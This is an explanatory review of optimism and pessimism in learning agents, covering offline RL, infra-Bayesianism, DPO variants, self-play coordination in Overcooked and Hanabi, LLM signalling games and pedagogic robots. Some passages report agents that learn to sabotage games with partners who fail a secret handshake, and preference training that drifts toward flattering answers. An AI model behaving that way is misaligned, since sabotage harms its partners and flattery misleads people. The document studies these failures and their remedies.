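Suppose a log covers 100 actions that are all truly worth 0, and an agent estimates the value of each from a few noisy records. The errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 1, and are as likely to be too low as too high. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average, or about 3.9 with 10,000 actions. UCB1 would play that action, get about 0 and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't collect new data to correct the estimate, so it goes into use expecting about 2.5.

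This mistake does no harm when all the actions are equally good. But it matters if one action is instead worth 1 and appears in the log so often that its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The highest of the other 99 estimates is still about 2.5, so the agent would pick the good action in fewer than one log in a million. The agent's code contains no optimistic rule and its errors are symmetric, but it acts optimistically only because it picks the maximum of noisy estimates, an effect sometimes called the optimizer's curse.

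In problems with several steps, the agent also takes maxima while calculating values, because the value of an action depends on the best action available afterwards. The log may have no record of that next action. Rawat points out that the agent may then use the arbitrary value it started with, if that value is high. A neural network can likewise give an unfamiliar action a high value, and no data will correct it.

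Such errors are harder to catch with records held back from training than errors in ordinary prediction tasks, because a different policy produced the records. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged runs that resemble what the new policy would have done. If the log comes from someone who flipped a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action, only about one run in a million matches the new policy throughout. Jiang and Xie describe other methods that need far less data because many different sequences of actions pass through the same states, but the log must still cover the states and actions that the new policy would use.

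### Why pessimism needs less data

Buckman and colleagues proved a general bound on what an agent loses by trusting its estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of a choice x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x\* be the best choice and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of [ (f(x\*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − f̂(x)) ] + max over x of [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

The first term is small if there is at least one good choice that the agent doesn't badly underestimate, but the second is small only if the agent doesn't badly overestimate any choice. A log of expert demonstrations keeps the first term small but contains little information about the many policies the expert never followed. An agent that trusts its estimates from the log may therefore need data about every policy to guarantee a good result.

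Buckman and colleagues argue that the real loss will often be close to this worst case. Most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, and a log of practical size covers only a small fraction of them. The agent will probably overestimate some of the policies the log doesn't cover, and the policy it picks will probably be bad.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. Let u(π) be an upper limit, with high probability, on the error in the estimated value of policy π, and let α set the amount of pessimism from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With high probability, the loss is at most

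min over π of [ loss of π + (1 + α) · u(π) ] + (1 − α) · max over π of u(π)

At α = 1 the last term disappears, so the log only has to cover one good policy well, but that policy's own uncertainty counts double. In the example with 100 actions, suppose the agent subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate. The good action then scores about 0.7 and the best of the others about −0.5, and the agent picks the good one in about 99% of logs.

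For problems with several steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which applies the penalty at every step:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ(s, a) is large where the log has few records of action a in state s. An optimistic planner would add a term of this kind as a bonus instead of subtracting it.

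In a small gridworld, Buckman and colleagues varied the size of the log and the skill of the policy that produced it. Plain imitation did well only when that policy was good, and the face-value method did well only when the log contained enough random behaviour. The method with an uncertainty penalty did best overall. They then tried four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with logs of 500,000 steps. At the time nobody could compute useful uncertainties for neural networks, so the pessimistic agent there used a cruder penalty for departing from the logged behaviour. It matched the logging policy when that policy was near-optimal and improved somewhat on more random ones. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while the face-value method was nearly optimal on logs with moderate randomness. Because the cruder penalty never shrinks as the log grows, the agent may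 fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows how the best achievable error depends on what the log covers. For n logged runs of H steps each, if the log covers everything, the error is √(H³/(n·d)) up to constants and logarithms, where d is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the log. A method that takes the log at face value achieves this. If the log covers only what the best policy does, the error is √(H³SC/n), again up to constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and C is the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a place to how often the log does. With 100 states, C = 2 and d = 0.0001, reaching the same error takes 50 times fewer runs under the second formula. So pessimism is most useful when a log is narrow but includes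 good behaviour, and it offers little advantage when the log is broad.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter instead used pessimism to prevent disasters that designers cannot list in advance. Their agent does interact with the world. It applies the pessimist's rule to its most probable world models, which together cover a share β of its belief. It would hardly explore on its own, so it can hand over control to a mentor, as Mentee can.

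At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands control to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its best worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and can do better. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½ and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

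Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before and that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. For every such event E, the agent's models include a doomed copy of the real world, which is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. As long as E has not happened, no observation can favour the real world over the copy. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy among its models, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks another policy or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

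1 − (1 − β) / w(E)

where w(E) is the probability the agent gave the doomed copy at the outset. Designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. If they trust the mentor not to cause E either, it probably never happens.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the doomed copy starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which raises the probability of the true model and, as long as E doesn't happen, of its copy. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent won't bring about an unprecedented cure unless the mentor takes the decisive step. No one could build the agent for a rich set of models, because it must update a probability for every one of them.

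### The worst case within each hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is one of the agent's models. On the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy explained why this can't hold for an agent that is part of the world. The agent has to compute with all its models, and each one must therefore be simpler than the agent, so none can describe a world that contains the agent. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this case.

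A hypothesis in this framework can be a partial description. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. It makes no claim about the odd-numbered bits, so it corresponds to a whole set of world models, one for each way they might behave. Within the set, the agent assumes the worst. It would bet on the next even bit, but not on an odd one. Across hypotheses it uses ordinary probabilities. If hypothesis i is the set Hᵢ with probability wᵢ, the score of a policy is

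Σ wᵢ · min over ν in Hᵢ of V(π, ν)

A worst-case agent can contradict its own plans when it learns something. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) gives an example with two possible worlds, in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the correct side earns an average of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" every time.

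Now the coin lands heads. If the agent looks only at what it can still earn, both answers have a worst case of 0, so it has no reason left to follow the plan. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore keeps a record of what the plan would have earned had the coin landed tails. Weighted by the odds, this is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, the worst case is 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", as before.

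Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, found the choice of worst-case reasoning odd. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give all the same results, with suitable changes elsewhere, and doubted that risk aversion was enough reason to prefer the worst case. The developers' side replied that the purpose was to obtain guarantees. If the true world is in the set of worlds that make up a hypothesis, a policy will earn at least its worst case in that set. Its best case is only an upper bound, so it could still earn nothing. The developers' side also conceded that a best-case reasoner can be made to behave the same way in puzzles where someone predicts the agent's choice.

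The guarantees for UCB1 and other optimistic learners depend on repeated tests. A worst-case value holds before any test, so it suits an agent that can't risk one.

### A small working version

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. They tested it on two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid more often also had a small chance of losing the player 1,000, which made it worse than the other by 9.6 per play on average. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky and used ordinary probabilities for which machine paid more often. The competing agents maximised expected value, so they also needed a probability that the world was risky.

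| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Expected value, assuming 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Expected value, assuming 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Expected value, assuming 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism helped only when the competing agent's probability was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the pessimist's median regret was 39.6, which means it played the worse machine about 99 times out of 100. The pessimist was protected only because its designers had included the risky world among its hypotheses. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions don't change the agent's situation, so it is far from an agent that could act in an open-ended world.

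In another test, one machine's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and either could change at every step. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first had paid better for a thousand plays in a row. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that an adversary might be making the first machine look attractive. If there is no adversary and the first machine does pay better, the agent misses the extra winnings.

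### What pessimism costs

An agent that assumes the worst can stay wrong for as long as an attacker's victim can. The robot that never tries the bridge, even where a fall is harmless, gets no evidence that the bridge is fast. Pessimism can also make offline agents miss good options. If one of the 99 rarely recorded actions were truly worth 3, an agent that subtracted three standard deviations from its estimates would choose that action in only about a quarter of logs, while an agent that used its estimates without adjustment would choose it in about two-thirds.

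If the set of models is too wide, the worst case can also become useless for comparing actions. Suppose the robot's models include a landslide that would destroy it on either route before it earned anything. The road and the bridge then both have a worst case of 0, so the pessimist has no reason to prefer either. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor. An infra-Bayesian agent could treat the landslide as a separate hypothesis with a probability such as 5%. That hypothesis would add 0.05 × 0 = 0 to the score of each route, so the choice would depend on the other hypotheses. But this works only if the designer can justify a probability for the landslide, and avoiding such probabilities was one reason for using the worst case.

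The right amount of pessimism is therefore somewhere between none and the maximum. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that planning for the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good. A better level is hard to find offline by trial and error. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning the pessimism parameter α would mean running each candidate policy in the real environment, which offline learning does not allow.

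### Optimism and pessimism in preference training

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model made before this training.

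Exploratory Preference Optimization, introduced in 2024, is an optimistic version of DPO for developers who can keep collecting comparisons. It adds a term to DPO's training objective. Among models that fit the comparisons about equally well, this term favours those under which the best achievable reward would be high. In practice, this shifts probability from familiar responses to ones that people have not yet judged. If a new response is worse than the model predicted, the next comparisons lower its estimated value, much as another play lowers a slot machine's score in UCB1.

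Chi-squared preference optimization, also from 2024, is a pessimistic version of DPO for a fixed set of comparisons. It changes how DPO translates reward into probability. Let z be the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and under the reference model. DPO treats the response's reward as λ · log z plus a constant, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The pessimistic version replaces log z with z + log z.

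The extra z matters most for large overestimates. Suppose λ is 0.1, an ordinary response has a z of 1, and an error in the data makes a rare response look better than the ordinary one by 1. DPO would make the rare response about 22,000 times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-million response would appear about 2% of the time. The pessimistic version would make it about 9 times as likely, but would limit a rare response that really is excellent just as much.

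The ordinary penalty gives some protection. For a related bandit problem, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a result showing that greedy sampling, without added pessimism, can also learn at a fast rate from fixed data. But the error bound contains the factor e^η, where η is the inverse of the penalty's strength. At a strength of 0.1, that factor is again about 22,000, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the penalty is strong enough to keep the new policy close to the old one.

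Both preference methods address errors caused by too few comparisons. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, the optimistic method will collect more comparisons that favour flattery. The pessimistic method will limit how far the model moves towards flattery, but will still treat a well-documented preference for it as reliable data.

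## Game partners trained only with copies of themselves

Unlike an agent that learns from a fixed log, an agent trained by self-play can test its guesses. It does so millions of times, but only by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced chess and Go agents that beat the best human players. In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same score, it can produce agents that play almost perfectly with their own copies but fail with anyone else.

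### Choosing both players

Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play in a common-payoff game looks for

max over π₁ and π₂ of J(π₁, π₂)

To the first player, the second player is part of the world. The formula therefore has the same double maximum as the optimist's rule in the bridge example, because it maximizes over both the agent's policy and the partner's response to that policy. This is harmless in training, where the programmer controls both players and can give the agent the partner that suits it. The assumption that the partner will respond in the most convenient way becomes false when a designer pairs the agent with someone else.

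*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9.

In a simple coordination game, two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever, because two agents that train together can score 1 on one of the other nine. Chance decides which of the nine each pair settles on, so when agents from two separately trained pairs meet, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever, which would be the better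 choice for strangers even if it scored only 0.12. More training doesn't help, because the agents already score 1 in every training game and never train with a stranger.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the nine equal levers for one of the players before each training game. An agent that favours one of them matches its partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever has no equal, so it stays in place and the agent learns to pull it. The remedy works only if both designers use it, since an agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing with a self-play partner. But Hu and colleagues prove that once one designer adopts other-play, the other can't do better than to adopt it too.

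"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination also tests other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with separately trained ones. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

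Shuffling the colours in training raised the score with new partners to 15.32 and left the other score almost unchanged. Making the agents predict which cards were playable raised the score with new partners to 17.65, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 with the best agent trained with both changes, compared with 9.15 with an existing self-play agent.

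### Two cooks in a kitchen

Self-play has a better record in competitive games than in cooperative ones because assuming a perfect opponent is pessimistic. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, an agent that assumes perfect play from its opponent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a common-payoff game, an agent that assumes perfect play from its partner expects 8 and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

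To study this with people, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for a reward of 20. The kitchen has five layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a side of the kitchen that suits different jobs.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel around a loop without blocking each other.
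- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a long way round, so passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and split them into two sets. They trained a neural network on each set to imitate the players. One network was available for training agents, and the other stood in for a person during tests. Both were much weaker on the last two layouts than on the first three.

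One agent had trained by self-play, and another came from a population of three agents that had trained with each other. A third, the human-aware agent, had learned by reinforcement learning with the first imitation of human play as its partner. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human stand-in, where they struggled to match even the plain imitation. The human-aware agent did considerably better with the stand-in.

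Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. On the two layouts where this was feasible, it too did well with a copy of itself and badly with the stand-in, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. A planner given an exact model of the stand-in did well, but one that used the other imitation as its model often got stuck in a loop. A roughly correct model of the partner therefore helped the learning agent but not the planner.

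### Why people narrowed the gap

In the user study, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and population agents on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. Including the uncooperative games left the advantage over self-play just short of significance (p = 0.06).

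Their main explanation for the smaller gap is that people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if a person was standing in the way. People noticed and kept clear. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The stand-in could not learn the agent's habits, so tests with it made self-play look worse than it was with people. The human-aware agent had less to gain from people adapting because its habits were easier to work with.

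The human-aware agent also lost some of its advantage because it trained with an imperfect imitation of people. The imitation predicted people badly on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so this agent had wrong expectations there too. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings after the user study and updated only the simulated results.

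People could not make up for all of the self-play agent's failures by adapting to it. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the agent used only the top pot and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was busy filling the other pot.

### Partners with other habits and other tastes

An obvious remedy is to train the agent with more kinds of partners. Fictitious co-play, introduced in 2021, first trains several self-play pairs separately. It then trains a final agent to work with all of the resulting agents and with earlier, less skilled versions of them. This removes the assumption that the partner has the same habits and skill as the agent.

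A pool of training partners can prepare an agent only for partners like those in the pool. In the lever game, every self-play agent in the pool would pull one of the nine equal levers. The final agent would get no reward in training for pulling the tenth lever, so it would never learn to choose it. Hu and colleagues note that such methods must fail in the lever game, and they also tried training a population for Hanabi without success.

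Every partner in a fictitious co-play pool tries to maximise the game's score, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a cooking game. In its Distant Tomato layout, cooks can make a soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. All the partners in the pool learned to make onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, this agent adds onions to the pot. The mixed soup matches no order and scores nothing.

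Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners private rewards for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The size of each reward is random, so some partners are rewarded for things that don't raise the score. The final agent trains with these partners to maximise the real score. With a scripted partner that did nothing but put tomatoes in the pot, the agent scored 277.9, while three methods without private rewards scored between 15.6 and 23.3.

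Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, and they preferred the hidden-utility agent when they could play however they liked. When they were trying to score, it was the only agent in Distant Tomato that ever added a tomato to a pot that already held some. It scored about as well as the others with volunteers who chose onions, so allowing for other tastes barely lowered its score. On the original layouts, with imitations of human play as partners, it matched the best rival or did only slightly better. The method still assumes that the designer can list the events people might care about, and that a partner's tastes stay the same during a game.

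### Learning several conventions

A large pool of partners can also contain many versions of the same strategy. Two cooks who divide the work identically but walk different routes are different by some measures, although either could replace the other. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore count two conventions, or shared ways of playing, as different only if players from one do badly with players from the other. Their method trains one convention at a time and rewards each new one for scoring well with itself and badly with those already found.

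This reward can have the unwanted effect of teaching an agent to open with a secret handshake, such as leaving a plate in a strange place. If its partner doesn't respond correctly, the agent identifies it as an outsider and sabotages the game. The agent then scores badly with outsiders even if it cooks the same way they do.

Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with mixed-play. Each mixed game begins with moves from both insiders and outsiders and switches without notice to a normal game between insiders. An agent that turns to sabotage after a failed handshake would then ruin some games it is supposed to win. In a small test game, agents trained without mixed-play sabotaged 16% of their games with an outsider, and agents trained with it sabotaged none.

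An agent trained on eight conventions scored an average of 3.68 with 25 people in Coordination Ring, compared with 2.08 for ordinary self-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Yet in its games, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one ordinary self-play had found, so clashing conventions were probably not the only reason the self-play agent did poorly. Nobody followed a single convention perfectly, and an agent that knew only one would have kept running into situations it had never seen.

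### What the original kitchen measures

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether unfamiliar situations cause the failures. On each layout, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play. They also trained ten more by self-play, but started those agents' games from situations that had come up when the first ten played each other. The table shows average scores.

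| Layout | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, new partner | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had hardly any gap to begin with. On the other three, varied starts removed much of the gap, although the agents never trained with a new partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchen mostly tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination.

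This weakens but doesn't remove the case that self-play agents fail in the kitchen because they count on a particular partner. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction, a gap of 71 points remained. Carroll and colleagues' joint planner also did badly with the stand-in, even though it could plan from any situation. Its expectation that the partner would play perfectly can explain that failure, but unfamiliarity can't.

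Gessler and colleagues then built a harder kitchen, OvercookedV2, in which varied starts are not enough. Each cook sees only part of the room, there are several recipes, and in some layouts only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, but pressing it loses points. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one such layout they scored 154 with their own partner and −55 with a new one, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by standing still. The score dropped because cooks who misread the code deliver the wrong soup and lose points.

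With new partners, varied starts raised the score to −17, other-play raised it to 4, and fictitious co-play raised it to 46. But fictitious co-play scored only 64 even with its own partner. The layouts where cooks have to work out a code during the game, using only feedback on whether a delivery was correct, were harder still, and no method averaged more than 23 on them with new partners.

### New partners in new kitchens

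Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens. Their agent trained only by self-play, but the kitchen kept changing, so a habit such as always using the top pot would soon fail.

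Jha and colleagues compared their agent with agents that had trained on a single layout, including one trained by fictitious co-play. On 100 new layouts, the agents trained by fictitious co-play and by E3T, the best single-layout method, scored 0. On the five original layouts, Jha and colleagues' agent did better with new partners than the single-layout agents did, even though it had never seen those layouts and the other agents had trained on them.

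Eighty people then played with the agents on Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Jha and colleagues' agent outscored fictitious co-play but not E3T, which had trained on those layouts. People still rated their agent more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way, or following a person's poor plan, can make an agent pleasant to play with but lower the score.

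Training in varied kitchens doesn't stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined several agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method. When holding an onion at the same spot in the Counter Circuit kitchen, some agents preferred to walk left and others to use the pot above them. In a simpler game, where both players must stand on the same one of two goals, such agents scored well with familiar partners but much lower with new ones.

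Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a method that varies both partner and kitchen. They first train several self-play agents across many kitchens and keep early, middle and late versions of each. A final agent then trains with this pool, again across many kitchens. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's move. When the researchers removed this prediction task, scores with new partners fell.

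In the game with two goals, the final agent scored about twice as much as Jha and colleagues' agent when both the partner and the goal positions were new. It also had the best average with new partners on the five original layouts and on 100 others, none of which it had seen in training. In games with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored higher than all five rivals, and people rated it more adaptive and less frustrating. The rivals included Jha and colleagues' agent and three that used diverse pools on a single layout. They did not include E3T, which had earned the highest scores with people in the 2025 study.

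The agent appears to adjust to its partner's skill instead of assuming that every partner is competent. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs a single onion and another, closer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the closer pot and leaves the last onion to the partner. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and finishes that soup itself. But all these tests took place in the original, fully visible kitchen, so they don't show whether the method can handle the private information in OvercookedV2.

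### Signals that only seem natural

Language models can make the same mistake without having learned a game by self-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without reducing their payoff, but they have never agreed on what the light means. She can also remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces their payoff by 5 but guarantees them the remaining 5. If Bob always guesses, the light is the better choice only if he has more than a 75% chance of reading it correctly.

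Pairs of different models often used the light and scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but still chose "on" for cat to avoid paying for the wall. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. The hopeful assumption is visible in these models' written reasoning but isn't stated anywhere in a self-play agent's code.

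Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. With this information, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The models had no consistent idea of which code was natural, so even copies of the same model misread each other. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

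Hayler and colleagues also tried a variation on the levers in which one lever has a slightly higher payoff, 1.01, and a big red arrow points to another. Choosing either of these levers would work if everyone did the same. When the models wrote programs to play the game, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one the arrow pointed to in all six runs.

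Their remedy is a short instruction that independent developers could agree to give their agents: avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. But in games where players can develop a convention as they play, the same instruction made them keep choosing the safe option, so they never developed a code that would have earned more.

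## Robots that assume a person is teaching them

The language models in the light game at least had the information that the light was a signal. A robot that helps people often has to learn what they want from their ordinary behaviour, without information about whether they mean it as a signal.

Designers have robots learn goals from people because it is hard to write down a goal without loopholes. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards that would make a person's observed behaviour close to optimal. It assumes the person is simply pursuing the goal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls such a person literal. It describes a person as pedagogic if they choose actions to teach the robot the goal.

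*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that people can have good reason to teach robots. CIRL is a common-payoff game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. A person who isn't trying to teach makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are better by some unknown margin and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

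The robot in this example expects an actual person, and the teaching still works. A designer can go further and build a robot that expects to be taught.

### One walk on the pavement

Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose it starts out considering both answers equally likely, then watches a person who could reach their destination equally well by grass or pavement. If grass is forbidden, anyone would take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

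The person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes literal behaviour (a "literal robot") calculates

P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A robot that assumes the person is teaching it (a "pedagogic robot") replaces the last 0.5 with 0, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. It becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was only walking somewhere, that certainty is unjustified, and grass may in fact be allowed. Seeing the person on the grass the next day would correct the literal robot. But Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so the pedagogic robot could not recover unless its designer had allowed for some noise in people's behaviour.

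### The worse of two mistakes

Either robot can meet the wrong kind of person, and Milli and Dragan prove which mismatch is worse. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when person H works with robot R. H₀ is the literal person and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to H₀, meaning that no other robot policy earns more with that person. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who only has to make an improving response to R₀, meaning that they do at least as well with it as H₀ does. They needn't be a perfect teacher. R₁, the pedagogic robot, is the best response to H₁. In any common-payoff game,

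U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so H₀ can't do better with R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

In the grass example, suppose the payoff depends on the squared error of the robot's probability, so a smaller error is better.

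| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Assuming that a person is teaching when they aren't is therefore at least as bad as failing to recognize teaching. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet faces the same choice as the robot at the bridge. An optimist would choose the pedagogic robot because it has the best best case, and a pessimist would choose the literal robot because it has the better worst case. A designer who goes by expected value also needs to know what share of people teach, and the theorem doesn't say how large that share must be to favor the pedagogic robot. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the smaller average error if more than 60% of people are teaching.

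### When people tried to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points, earning two cents per point. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, giving eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, only participants' own points counted. In the pedagogic condition, the experimenters also told participants that another person would learn from their route before playing on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Participants in the pedagogic condition more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

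Each robot then guessed the reward function from the routes. The pedagogic robot did worst with literal people, as the theorem predicts. It should have beaten the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse, by a margin that was not statistically significant. It used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to match these same demonstrations. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot beat the literal one, so it had failed with real people because the model did not describe them accurately.

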